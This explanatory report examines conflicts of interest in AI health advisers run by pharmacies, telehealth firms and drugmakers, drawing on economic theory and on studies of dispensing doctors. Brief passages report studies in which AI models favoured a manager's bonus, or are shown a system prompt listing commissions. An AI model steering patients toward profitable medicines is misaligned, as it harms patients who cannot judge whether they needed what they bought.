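# Conflicts of interest in AI health advisers owned by medicine sellers

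## The conflict of interest and how a consultation leads to a sale

Online pharmacies, retailers, telehealth firms and drugmakers now run AI assistants that answer health questions. A user describes a complaint, the assistant asks a few questions and suggests what to do, and often the same app sells the medicine. These assistants are seller-owned advisers, meaning that they give health advice and belong to companies that earn money from selling medicines. *China's AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems* (Athni, 2026) reports that JD Health, the health arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com, handles more than 500,000 online AI consultations a day.

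China has just over 4 million physicians for more than 1.4 billion people, and people who cannot easily reach a clinic gain a lot from a service that can answer a health question at midnight and deliver medicine soon after. But the owner earns more when a conversation ends in a purchase, and patients often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed what they bought. Few researchers have tested the assistants that medicine sellers run, so it is still largely unknown whether the advice favors the owner's income, by how much, and what could prevent it.

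### What counts as a conflict of interest

A committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined conflicts of interest in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. By its definition, professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation makes it more likely that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgment about a primary one.

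A health adviser's primary interest is the patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count and therefore to regulate; the committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. A pharmacy can legitimately want to earn a living, but this becomes a problem when it outweighs the patient's welfare in a decision.

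A pharmacy's AI assistant has a conflict of interest because of who owns it and how the owner earns money, whether or not the conflict affects its advice. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) similarly argues that a tie to a seller does not prove intent, and that an operator's ability to configure a chatbot to favour its own products does not prove that the operator has done so.

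Advisers can also be influenced without noticing, and the committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions. An adviser's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence that the advice was unbiased. The committee argues against simply checking the decisions themselves, because patients usually lack the knowledge to do it, experts may do it only after the harm has occurred, and many medical decisions are close calls with a decent reason on each side.

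Steering is a shift in a recommendation toward whatever makes money for the adviser or its owner. An adviser that also sells medicine can steer without giving a wrong answer. Consistently favoring the profitable option when more than one recommendation is reasonable would be enough to raise sales, and no single conversation would reveal the pattern.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose someone has had heartburn most evenings for a month and opens a pharmacy's app. Details differ between countries and companies, but the sequence is roughly this:

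1. The symptom. The user describes the heartburn, and the assistant asks about timing, other symptoms and current medicines. Usually the owner earns nothing yet, though some charge a fee per consultation or a membership. Amazon offers its Prime customers membership of One Medical, the clinic chain whose app contains its Health AI assistant, for $9 a month.
2. Triage. The assistant judges how urgent the complaint is and whether it calls for self-care, a pharmacy, a doctor or an emergency department. Nobody pays for this judgment as such, but it decides who earns later. Advice to eat earlier in the evening brings the owner nothing. A referral to the platform's own doctor may bring a consultation fee, while a referral to an outside hospital normally brings nothing.
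3. The suggested treatment. The assistant names a medicine, say an acid-reducing tablet. The owner still earns nothing from the patient, though a manufacturer may be paying it to advertise the product in the same app.
4. The prescription. If the medicine requires one, a doctor on the platform reads the case and decides. The doctor earns a fee or a salary.
5. The pharmacist's check. A pharmacist looks for wrong doses and for clashes with other medicines, and earns a salary, often from the company that is about to make the sale.
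6. Checkout. The patient pays, and the seller keeps the drug markup, or margin: the difference between what it paid for the medicine and what it charges. A pharmacy that buys a pack for $6 and sells it for $10 has a markup of $4.
7. Delivery. A courier earns a fee. If the patient has a subscription, the seller earns its markup again with every shipment.

The human steps are easiest to see at hospitals. *Patient-Centric Mobile Medical Services Accessed Through Smartphones* describes the online clinic of Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital, where patients choose a doctor and pay before the consultation, then pay for the medicines only after a pharmacist has handled the prescription. At the online hospital in *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services*, pharmacists review prescriptions with the help of monitoring software. Neither example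 involves a retailer's AI, so they show the order of the steps but not how carefully a seller's staff carry them out.

The important judgments are made during triage, treatment and prescription, but most of the money comes from the sale that follows, so a cheap or free consultation can make commercial sense. Consultations on online pharmacies can bring in customers for the medicines and devices they sell, as 林 (2026) observes in *上半年卖药，京东健康赚了34.35亿元*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

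Some companies put the sale before the consultation. Hims & Hers' *Form 10-K*, the American telehealth company's annual report to the US securities regulator, describes a customer who finds and purchases an offering, then meets a medical provider online, then receives the delivery. The clinician therefore decides on an order that the customer has already placed. Hims & Hers' *About the company* states that only licensed providers make the prescribing decisions. Both descriptions can be true, but the sequence still matters because the company loses a sale it was about to complete if the provider refuses.

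### Four ways of earning from the advice

A pharmacy or retailer that owns an adviser gains from almost any purchase, and most from those with the widest markup. JD Health, for example, earned 33.9 billion of its 40.9 billion yuan in revenue from medicines and health products in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Advisers differ in how closely they tie advice to the owner's shop. Amazon's assistant can pass a prescription renewal to Amazon Pharmacy, but patients may use another pharmacy, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App*.

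A telehealth firm that sells its own treatments has a narrower range of products. Hims & Hers, for example, focuses on conditions that typically require recurring prescriptions, such as hair loss and weight loss, and its own pharmacies fill most of those prescriptions. Such a firm gains when one of its treatments suits a patient and the patient stays on it, but has much less to gain from a patient whose problem its treatments don't cover.

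Drugmakers have an even narrower interest, in their own brands. Eli Lilly and Pfizer run platforms, LillyDirect and PfizerForAll, that refer patients to telehealth companies whose clinicians can prescribe the makers' drugs. *Durbin, Sanders, Warren, Welch Release Investigative Report* (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2026) summarises four US senators' nine-month investigation of these platforms and the telehealth companies that the drugmakers paid. TechTarget reported from the senators' findings that 74% of 4,394 people who had a telehealth visit through LillyDirect received a prescription. At one telehealth company, every patient whom the platform referred received a prescription (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2026).

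Those figures don't show how many prescriptions were unnecessary, because it is not known how many patients qualified for the drug. Most people who visit a drugmaker's website have come for a drug, and many may well qualify for it. The Spokesman-Review printed Lilly's reply that its affiliated providers "exercise their own clinical judgment". The prescribers were human clinicians, so the episode illustrates the business arrangement but offers no evidence about AI.

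Advisers funded by advertising are a useful comparison with seller-owned ones. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The company says that it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what the answers say. OpenAI holds no stock of medicines and earns no markup on them. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five American assistants, of which only Amazon's leads to a pharmacy with the same owner. The distinction between advertising-funded and seller-owned advisers is less clear in China, where JD Health sells medicines and also sells advertising to the brands on its platform.

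Other payment schemes create different incentives. WeDoctor, a Chinese platform with more than 240 million registered users, earns part of its income from city governments through capitation, a fixed sum for each person it looks after. Athni argues that this ties its income to patients' health instead of the volume of services. Under capitation, medicine is a cost to the platform, so it has no reason to oversell and may have a reason to undertreat.

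### The parts of an AI assistant

To the user an assistant looks like a single thing. It has several parts, and different companies may control them.

The central part of an AI health adviser is its model, usually a large language model. This is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, which lets it answer questions. A medicine seller may build its own model, as JD Health has, or rent one from an AI company.

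The operator then gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply to every conversation and are normally hidden from the user. *The Missing Red Line* (2026), a study of AI models under commercial pressure, includes one for a supplement shop called VitaMax. The prompt lists five products for people worried about blood sugar, with the price and commission for each. It instructs the model to help customers find what suits them and to mention the premium options when appropriate. The cheapest product costs $24.99 and carries a 15% commission, about $3.75. The most expensive costs $149.99 a month and carries a 50% commission, about $75. The prompt does not instruct the model to push the most expensive product, but it does include the commission figures.

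Retrieval supplies facts that the model did not learn in training, or that change too often for training to keep up. Before the model answers, a search program finds the entries in the seller's catalogue that match the question and gives them to the model. If the catalogue lists three heartburn tablets, the model receives prices and descriptions for those three but not for a rival's cheaper tablet. The model may still have learned about the rival product in training, but it has no purchase link for that product.

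Finally, developers can train a model further on feedback. They collect a score for each answer, such as a user's rating or an expert's grade, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an operator based the score on conversion, the share of conversations that end in a purchase, training would favour the kinds of answer that lead to sales, even if nobody instructed the model to sell.

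The screen around the answer matters as well. Wójcik and colleagues imagine two chatbots that give the same sound advice to talk to a clinician. One stops there, while the other also shows a button that opens a pre-filled booking form for an affiliated clinic and leaves users to search separately for other clinics. A reviewer who read only the text would rate the two as equal. Outsiders can see the buttons, but they can study an assistant's hidden instructions only by observing how it behaves.

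### Three harms

The patient with heartburn could come to harm in three ways.

One harm is that the patient buys a medicine they do not need. Smaller, earlier meals might have been enough to relieve the heartburn, and the tablets cost money and may cause side effects for no benefit. This harm is hard to notice, because the heartburn may fade anyway and the patient will credit the tablets.

Overprescribing includes recommending a needlessly expensive medicine as well as an unneeded one. For example, an adviser might recommend a branded tablet when an unbranded one with the same active ingredient would work as well. The patient still gets a suitable treatment, so the only harm is the extra expense. This form of overprescribing is probably the easiest to measure, because anyone with a price list can check for it.

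Wrong triage, in which the assistant sells a remedy to someone who needed a referral, is much more dangerous and, one hopes, rarer. Heartburn with weight loss or trouble swallowing calls for an examination, and what feels like heartburn is occasionally a heart attack. The tablets may ease the symptoms for a while and so delay the diagnosis, while the seller records the sale like any other.

An assistant with no commercial ties can cause all of these harms through error, so finding them in a seller's assistant does not show that the owner's interest caused them. To test whether it did, researchers need to compare cases where the commercial interest differs but the patient is the same.

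### Doctors as the nearest comparison

Almost no such comparisons exist for seller-owned advisers. Wójcik and colleagues searched the literature in July 2026 and found two studies of commercial patterns in consumer health answers. Neither demonstrated steering toward an owner's products. One found that a language model's answers about GLP-1 drugs, the class used in the new weight-loss injections, were less commercially biased than ordinary search results. That study covered seventeen questions and a single family of models, which is too little to support a general conclusion.

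There is far more research on doctors. Dispensing doctors sell the medicines they prescribe and keep the margin, so the same party gives the advice and makes the sale, much as with a pharmacy's app. Governments have changed the rules on these margins, as China did when it banned hospital markups on medicines, so economists can compare what doctors prescribed before and after.

Unlike a doctor, an AI model has no income and gains nothing personally from the margin. This could weaken the comparison, since the model may have no incentive to sell unless the owner builds one in, but *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this offers much protection. The study gave models business decisions in which the person they reported to stood to gain. In one trial, a model calculated in its written reasoning that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lift operating income past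 a target and so earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models in the study could openly cite such a bonus as a business reason, without treating it as a conflict of interest. These were corporate decisions with the incentive spelled out, so the result may not apply to advising a patient with heartburn.

The evidence on dispensing doctors could understate the problem because an AI assistant works at a larger scale. Doctors decide individually, and some resist the profit incentive, whereas a company sets up its assistant once for everybody. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of what clinicians think of autonomous AI prescribing, warns that the developers of approved systems could become "effective prescribers at scale" while tied commercially to the pharmaceutical industry. At 500,000 consultations a day, a bias that produced one extra purchase per hundred consultations would add 5,000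 sales daily.

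## Economic theory of advisers who also sell

For decades, economists have studied advisers who also sell what they recommend, mostly doctors, garages and financial brokers. Their models assume that the adviser responds to financial incentives. Whether an AI adviser does is an open question, but the company that sets it up certainly does, so these models are a reasonable place to start.

### When an expert seller stays honest

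A buyer can judge a wine only after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a category of goods that are harder to judge, called credence goods. Even after buying one, the buyer can't tell whether they needed it or how good it is. The paper's typical example was repairs, but medicine is probably the most important one.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combined the later literature into one model. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. Only a customer with a major problem who gets the cheap treatment finds out that something went wrong. A customer who gets the expensive treatment for a minor problem feels just as well as one whose expert was honest.

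A dishonest expert can undertreat, overtreat, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment while providing the cheap one. Legal liability for insufficient treatment prevents undertreatment. If customers can see and prove which treatment they got, the expert can't overcharge. Neither safeguard stops overtreatment, which depends on the seller's margins.

Suppose a mild heartburn tablet costs a pharmacy $2 and sells for $6, while a stronger one costs $10 and sells for $25. The margins are $4 and $15, so a pharmacist who cares only about profit recommends the stronger tablet to everyone. If the stronger tablet sold for $14, it would also earn $4, and the pharmacist would gain nothing by lying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers would choose equal margins voluntarily, because customers who can work out the margins trust only sellers with equal margins and will pay more for advice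 they trust. This result requires customers to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is "obviously a very strong assumption". It also requires all customers to have the same chance of a major problem and to value a cure equally.

A seller has no financial reason to recommend one product over another only if the margins match in dollars. A shop that adds the same 40% to every product still earns more on the expensive ones. Experts with more work than they can handle are a partial exception, since they care about profit per hour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest looking for an expert with a long queue, but this doesn't help with AI assistants, which never have queues.

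The requirement of equal margins is even stricter for a health app, because the right advice is often to buy nothing, which earns no margin. The margins can then be equal only if every medicine also has a margin of zero, or if somebody pays the adviser for the advice itself, whatever it recommends.

The other safeguards work unevenly for medicines. Patients can read the box, so overcharging for a packaged drug is difficult. Liability is weak because many treatments fail through bad luck and nobody can prove in court that a pain has gone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think the Hippocratic Oath may replace liability for individual physicians, but not for profit-seeking institutions. A seller-owned adviser belongs to such an institution. Reputation helps only with failures that patients notice, such as missed heart attacks. An app that sells unnecessary tablets may still get good reviews.

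Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 people playing buyers and sellers. The theory predicts that either liability or verifiable treatment is enough for efficient treatment. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, verifiable treatment had at most a minor one, and letting sellers build a reputation changed little. Using equal margins to keep sellers honest depends on verifiable treatment, so this approach looks fragile even in a simple game.

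### The weight an adviser puts on the patient

Real advisers usually care about patients to some degree. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modelled a doctor who serves both a patient and a hospital, and weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit. The doctor would give up *a* dollars of profit for one dollar of patient benefit. When *a* = 1, the doctor values the two equally, which they call perfect agency. They thought *a* was most likely between 0 and 1, because hospitals have more bargaining power than patients.

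They worried mainly about too little care, because Medicare, the American public insurer, had just begun paying hospitals a fixed sum per case, so hospitals lost money on every extra service. They also noted that when a service brings in more than it costs, doctors may provide it past the point where it helps the patient. A drug markup creates this incentive.

For a single medicine the idea reduces to a short rule. The adviser recommends the drug when

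*a·b + m* > 0,

where *b* is the patient's net benefit in dollars, after counting the price and side effects, and *m* is the seller's margin. Suppose *b* is spread evenly from −10 to +10 across patients, so that the drug is worth buying for exactly half of them, and take a fairly conscientious adviser with *a* = 2. With no margin the adviser recommends the drug to 50% of patients. With a margin of $2 the cutoff falls from 0 to −1, and the share rises to 55%. With a margin of $6 the cutoff is −3 and the share is 65%.

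At the $6 margin, the extra patients are the 15 in every 100 for whom the tablet is slightly worse than nothing, with a net benefit between −$3 and zero. They lose $1.50 each on average, or $22.50 in total, while the seller earns an extra $90 from them. At the $2 margin, there are five extra patients, who lose an average of 50 cents each, or $2.50 in total. Tripling the margin multiplies the harm by nine, because both the number of extra patients and their average loss triple.

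Less conscientious advisers do much more damage:

| Weight on the patient (*a*) | Share advised to buy, margin $2 | Share advised to buy, margin $6 | Patients' loss per 100 consultations, margin $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 65% | $22.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | $90 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 100% | $250 |

The middle row is Ellis and McGuire's perfect agent. They meant perfect for society as a whole, where the seller's dollar counts as much as the patient's. A patient would want a much higher *a*, or no margin. (The figures hold the price fixed, so the larger margin comes from a better deal with the supplier. If the seller raised the price instead, *b* would fall for everyone.)

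Under this rule, a margin leads to bad recommendations only when the choice is close. If a drug would do a patient $50 worth of harm, an adviser with *a* = 2 and a $6 margin scores it at −94 and won't recommend it. Such an adviser would therefore sell antacids to someone having a heart attack only if it misjudged *b*.

When choosing between two drugs, the adviser compares *a·b + m* for each. If both are equally good for the patient, the *b* terms cancel and the adviser recommends the drug with the higher margin, even if the difference is one cent and however large *a* is. If the more profitable drug also costs the patient more, the adviser's concern for the patient, *a*, matters again. Suppose the cheapest and most expensive products in the supplement shop described earlier work equally well. The expensive one costs the customer about $125 more and pays about $71 more in commission, so an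 adviser recommends it only if *a* is below about 0.57. If an insurer paid the whole bill, the patient would bear no extra cost, and any adviser with some interest in the commission would choose the expensive product.

In an AI assistant, the model's training and hidden instructions determine *a*. The margin *m* affects the advice only if it reaches the model, for instance as a commission in the system prompt or through training that rewards sales.

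### Commissions, kickbacks and what a listener can learn

Firms often pay somebody else's adviser. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, analysed two firms that compete in this way, and named health services as one application. The adviser has a private estimate *q* of the chance that product A suits the customer better than product B. The firms pay commissions *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> on a sale. The adviser also loses an amount *w* when the customer gets the less suitable product, through fines, lost business or a bad conscience. As Inderst and Ottaviani derive, the adviser recommends A whenever *q* is at least

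*q\** = 1/2 − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>) / 2*w*.

With commissions of $6 and $2 and *w* = $20, the cutoff is 0.4, so the adviser recommends A to some customers when B is more likely to suit them. With *w* = $5, the cutoff drops to 0.1. If the commissions are equal, the cutoff is one half, however large they are. Two firms with the same costs end up paying equal commissions, so the advice is balanced.

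When competing sellers all pay an adviser commissions, those commissions can balance one another. This can't happen when a seller owns the adviser and is its only source of pay, because the adviser earns nothing for recommending a rival tablet that isn't in the seller's catalogue.

Inderst and Ottaviani also found that secrecy makes commissions larger. When a firm openly pays the adviser more, customers trust the recommendation less and the firm has to cut its price, which doesn't happen with a hidden kickback. Disclosure therefore always lowers commissions in their model, but it doesn't always improve efficiency. A firm with lower costs can afford to pay more, which steers customers toward the product that is cheaper to supply, and disclosure cuts that firm's commission most. This helps when advisers care little about suitability, because the low-cost firm then sells too much, but does harm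 when they care a lot, because it then already sells too little. Efficiency matters less to patients here than it might seem, because the firms in this model set prices that absorb the customer's whole expected benefit.

Inderst and Ottaviani's earlier paper, *Misselling through Agents* (2009), models a situation closer to that of an in-house adviser, in which one firm employs an agent to both find customers and advise them. The firm must pay commissions to make the agent look for customers, but these also tempt the agent to recommend the product to everyone. The firm can limit this by taking commissions back after complaints, but it hears about only some of the bad sales. Customers who expect misselling pay less, so the firm would gain by committing to a higher standard. Even so, the standard that firms set through self-regulation is lower than is best for society.

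An AI assistant works without commission, so its owner could avoid this problem. Developers would bring the problem back if they trained the assistant to increase conversions, because the score that rewards it for holding a customer's attention would also reward it for unsuitable sales.

Economic theory suggests that a patient can learn only a limited amount from an adviser known to be biased. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium such an adviser reveals only which broad range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired the proof and confirmed the theorem.

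In a standard example, the severity of a complaint is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The patient wants treatment that matches the severity, while the adviser wants treatment that would suit a complaint 10 points worse. Exact reports can't work, because the adviser would add 10 to each and the patient would learn to subtract it. But the adviser can credibly send one of two messages, "mild" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above. At exactly 30, the adviser is indifferent between the two, so it has no reason to lie about complaints on either side. If the adviser's bias is 5 points instead of 10, three messages are possible. If it is 25 or more, the adviser's words carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the best available communication improves as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

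The patient in this example knows the size of the bias and still loses the detail. Telling patients about a margin therefore lets them discount the advice, but it can't restore the information an unbiased adviser would have provided. Users who don't know about the margin may take "serious" at face value.

### The case for keeping advice and sales together

A patient who gets advice and medicine in one place saves time, and may be more likely to start the treatment and keep taking it. A pharmacy that holds the whole record can notice when a new medicine interacts badly with an old one. Economists call such savings economies of scope. Customers who go from one expert to another pay for diagnosis twice, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out. A large seller also has more repeat business to lose than a short-lived adviser. Dulleck and colleagues cite work on coronary artery disease in which combining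 diagnosis and treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, improved patients' health.

In the earlier example, suppose a rule separates the adviser from the pharmacy, which makes the advice unbiased but each purchase less convenient. With a $6 margin and an adviser at *a* = 2, separation leaves patients as a group worse off if the added inconvenience is equivalent to losing more than about 46 cents per purchase. The break-even point is $2 at *a* = 1 and $10 at *a* = 0.5. Integration is easy to defend when the adviser gives most weight to the patient's interests, and very hard to defend otherwise. The numbers are invented, but the argument depends on *a*, which nobody has measured for the assistants that medicine sellers run.

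Sales income can also pay for advice that people would otherwise go without. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled an AI platform with no competitors that chooses its quality, advertising and subscription prices. Advertising paid for useful service to some users who would have received none under subscriptions alone. Other users were worse off, including some who saw no advertisements, because the platform made its middle plans worse, which let it charge more for the ad-free one. In some settings, a moderate limit on advertising was better for consumers overall than either no limit or a ban. If drug margins work similarly, abolishing them could end some free consultations, but the model covers only advertising.

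### Competing platforms and wary users

Comparing several sellers may not be enough to protect patients. In the laboratory experiment, competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability it didn't make treatment more efficient, and sellers often provided too little treatment.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a user's own AI agent that collects recommendations from the agents of several platforms and picks one. Each platform can exaggerate an item's value to the user, which is measured on a scale up to 1. For example, if the true value is 0.4, a platform that exaggerates by half the gap between that value and 1 reports 0.7. When the user's agent doesn't check credibility, there is an equilibrium in which every platform reports 1. The reports then carry no information, so relying on them is no better than choosing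 at random.

It helps if the user's agent compares each item it chose with what the platform promised and marks down platforms that exaggerated. The number of interactions needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms, because the agent needs a separate record for each one. The guarantee also requires platforms to exaggerate fairly consistently. In a simulated market, users ended up better off than on their original platform. In a market built from Amazon data, the checks corrected some of the exaggeration, but users on average still did worse than if they had stayed on their original platform.

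Even this is optimistic for medicines, because Zheng and colleagues assume that users learn an item's true value after consuming it, which buyers of a credence good can't do.

Users can also change how they ask. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, studied searches of a source that profits from biased answers. They searched a shopping site for headsets with a maximum price of $19. The second result cost $21, but the others on the first page were under the limit, so the request influenced the ranking but did not fully control it. In their simplest example, the source earns a commission for putting the expensive product first and takes a loss if the user is dissatisfied. It follows the request when the loss is larger than the commission. Otherwise it shows its own ranking whatever the user asks for.

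Asking for the cheapest unbranded tablet with a particular ingredient might well work for a patient with heartburn, but it wouldn't help one who needs to know whether to take a tablet at all. A seller also loses few dissatisfied customers if patients can't tell that its advice was bad.

### Predictions

Some of these results would be hard to check in practice, but several give predictions that data on doctors or AI models could contradict:

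- Advisers who earn a margin recommend medicines more often, and do so less when the margin shrinks. The extra medicines go mainly to patients with a small or doubtful need. If they went mostly to patients whom the drug clearly harms, ignorance would be a better explanation than money.
- Abolishing the margin on medicines alone shifts advisers toward whatever still pays, such as tests or further consultations.
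- Patients who can judge the advice get less unnecessary treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. An AI assistant might similarly treat users differently if they write like clinicians.
- The choice between equivalent drugs responds to much smaller margins than the decision whether to recommend a drug. In a paired test, a model that gives slight weight to its owner's income could look unbiased on the question of whether to treat, and still choose the more profitable of two equivalent tablets nearly every time.

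## What doctors prescribe when they earn a margin on drugs

For decades, China's public hospitals depended on selling medicines. The government kept fees for consultations and operations low, paid only a small part of hospitals' costs, and let them sell drugs at a markup of about 15%. Before the reforms, medicines brought in roughly 40% of public hospitals' income. Most of that money went to suppliers, since the markup left a hospital only about 5 yuan of every 40 yuan in sales. But doctors could raise this income by prescribing, and their bonuses often depended on what their department earned. Expensive drugs also earned the hospital more, with a markup of 30 yuan on a box that cost it 200 yuan and 1.50 yuan on one that cost 10.

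Nearly all of these hospitals had the same markup, so their records don't show what doctors would have prescribed without it. Some researchers avoided this problem by sending in simulated patients. In other countries, margins differ between drugs, regions or years, and economists have used those differences to estimate how a margin affects prescribing. Their studies all concern human doctors, so they can only suggest how a seller-owned adviser would behave.

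### Choosing between similar drugs

In theory, even a small margin can lead a doctor to choose one drug over another that would suit the patient equally well. Japan is a good place to test this because many doctors there sell the medicines they prescribe. The government sets the selling price, and doctors buy each drug for less and keep the difference, which varies by drug.

*Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka, 2007) studied drugs for high blood pressure and found that the markup influenced which drug doctors chose. Doctors also considered the cost to their patients, according to the review of the Japanese work in *Generic substitution, financial interests, and imperfect agency* (2013).

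Iizuka (2012), in *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals*, studied how doctors in Japan chose between brand-name drugs and their generic copies. Doctors again responded to the difference in markup, but this time they often ignored what patients paid, which helps to explain why cheap generics spread slowly there. Iizuka reports that generics entered the market at 70% of the brand's price. Suppose a brand sells for 1,000 yen and the doctor keeps 10%, or 100 yen. The generic sells for 700 yen, so the doctor has to keep more than 14% of its price to earn as much. Generics sometimes had the larger markup, but only briefly.

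The main weakness of both studies is that the markups were not random. Manufacturers influence them through the discounts they offer. The studies will underestimate the margin's effect on prescribing if a company discounts a drug because doctors are abandoning it, and overestimate it if the company offers discounts where it expects doctors to respond most. Both studies also concern which drug a doctor picks, so they don't show whether the patient needed one.

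### Expensive drugs in English practices

In England, about one general practice in seven has its own dispensary, mostly for patients who live more than a mile from a pharmacy. These practices can buy expensive branded drugs at a discount, while the National Health Service (NHS) pays them back at a standard rate. *Do doctors in dispensing practices … prescribe more expensive drugs?* (Goldacre, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) analysed about 15 million prescriptions that 7,836 practices issued in January 2015. For four common classes of drug, the study listed the expensive products that work no better than the cheap ones.

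| Drug class | Expensive products, dispensing practices | Expensive products, other practices | Adjusted odds ratio | Cost per dose, dispensing vs other (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins (cholesterol) | 4.74% | 2.78% | 1.51 | 7.44 vs 6.27 |
| Proton pump inhibitors (heartburn, ulcers) | 1.61% | 1.46% | 1.11 | 5.57 vs 5.46 |
| ACE inhibitors (blood pressure) | 0.66% | 0.23% | 2.58 | 4.30 vs 4.24 |
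| Angiotensin receptor blockers (blood pressure) | 10.79% | 2.84% | 5.11 | 11.09 vs 8.19 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an expensive prescription in dispensing and non-dispensing practices, after adjusting for local deprivation, practice size and number of doctors. In absolute terms, the ratio of 5.11 amounts to about eight extra expensive prescriptions per hundred. For heartburn drugs, the difference is between one and two per thousand. If dispensing practices had prescribed at the same cost per dose as the others, the NHS would have saved about £7.5 million a year, or 2% of its spending on these four classes.

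A few practices probably account for much of this. The ten heaviest prescribers of expensive angiotensin receptor blockers in England were all dispensing practices, and they chose an expensive product 81% of the time. Goldacre and colleagues think only a small number of practices had noticed and acted on a financial opportunity. The average across a thousand independent practices may therefore be a poor guide to how a single company's AI adviser would behave, since it could resemble a typical practice or one of those ten.

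Goldacre and colleagues looked at the share of expensive products within each class, so their result doesn't depend on whether rural patients need more statins. But their data cover a single month and can't show that dispensing caused the difference, because doctors who care more about profit may be more likely to run a dispensary.

### Selling more medicine

Swiss cantons decide whether doctors may dispense drugs, while the federal government sets drug prices and markups nationwide. *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?* (Kaiser and Schmid, 2016) used the differences in cantonal rules and found that dispensing raised drug spending per patient by 34%.

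*Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior* (Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich, 2018) separates the increase in drug costs into the part due to more medicine and the part due to more expensive medicine. It uses 2008–2012 insurance data on 3,918 general practitioners (GPs) and 3,488 specialists, weighted so that dispensing doctors resembled non-dispensing doctors in their patients, experience and location. Dispensing raised yearly drug costs per patient by 52% (65 francs) among GPs and by 56% among specialists.

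The increase came from quantity. A GP's average patient received about 87 more days' worth of medicine a year, counting each drug separately. The average price of a day's supply fell by 4% for GPs and 20% for specialists. The fall in price is odd because the Swiss markup rises with the price of the drug. Burkhard and colleagues point out that the markup rises in steps and is capped at 240 francs per pack, so doctors gain nothing by choosing a more expensive drug once they reach the cap. They concede that this doesn't explain why a doctor would prefer the cheaper one.

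A later reform allowed a better test by letting doctors in the cities of Zurich and Winterthur dispense drugs from May 2012. Researchers compared their prescribing before and after that date with that of doctors outside the two cities, for whom nothing had changed (Schmid, 2022). *Rents for Pills* (Müller, Schmid and Gerfin, 2022) reports that drug costs rose by about $20 per patient. Another version of the paper puts the rise at 4–5% and finds that patients' health did not suffer. An earlier analysis by Müller found increases of up to 15%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

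The 5% and 52% estimates come from the same country, with the same markups, but part of the gap between them comes from different baselines. The estimates are closer in money terms, since the franc and the dollar were close in value and $20 is nearly a third of the 65 francs that Burkhard and colleagues found for GPs. Doctors who have dispensed for decades may also have adapted more fully than those who had just begun. But cantons that allow dispensing may differ from the others in ways that no dataset records, such as how readily people there take medicines. Burkhard and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their result. The reform study's result doesn't depend on that assumption, because the study follows the same places over time, and its smaller estimate is the more believable one for what happens when doctors start to earn a margin.

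English estimates are smaller still. *Financial incentives and prescribing behavior in primary care* (Bodnar, Gravelle and Gutacker, 2024) covered all types of drug from 2011 to 2018 and found that the drugs prescribed by dispensing practices cost 3.1% more per patient. Roughly half of the extra cost came from prescribing more medicine and half from prescribing more expensive medicine. Across England it added about £36 million a year, or 0.4% of NHS spending on drugs. However, the 3.1% is an average over all of a practice's patients, and the average dispensing practice could sell to only 47% of them. If doctors changed their prescribing only for those patients, the increase for them would be 6% or 7%.

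American urologists have recently begun to sell expensive pills for advanced prostate cancer from their own offices. *In-office dispensing of oral targeted agents by urology practices in men with advanced prostate cancer* found that men were more likely to start one of two such drugs once their practice dispensed, largely because of practices that began dispensing in 2015. *Impact of In-Office Dispensing Adoption by Urology Practices on Oral Specialty Drug Use* (2026) found that use of these drugs grew faster in markets where urology groups had begun dispensing. The groups that dispensed were larger, had better-off patients and more often owned radiation equipment, so they may have been expanding anyway.

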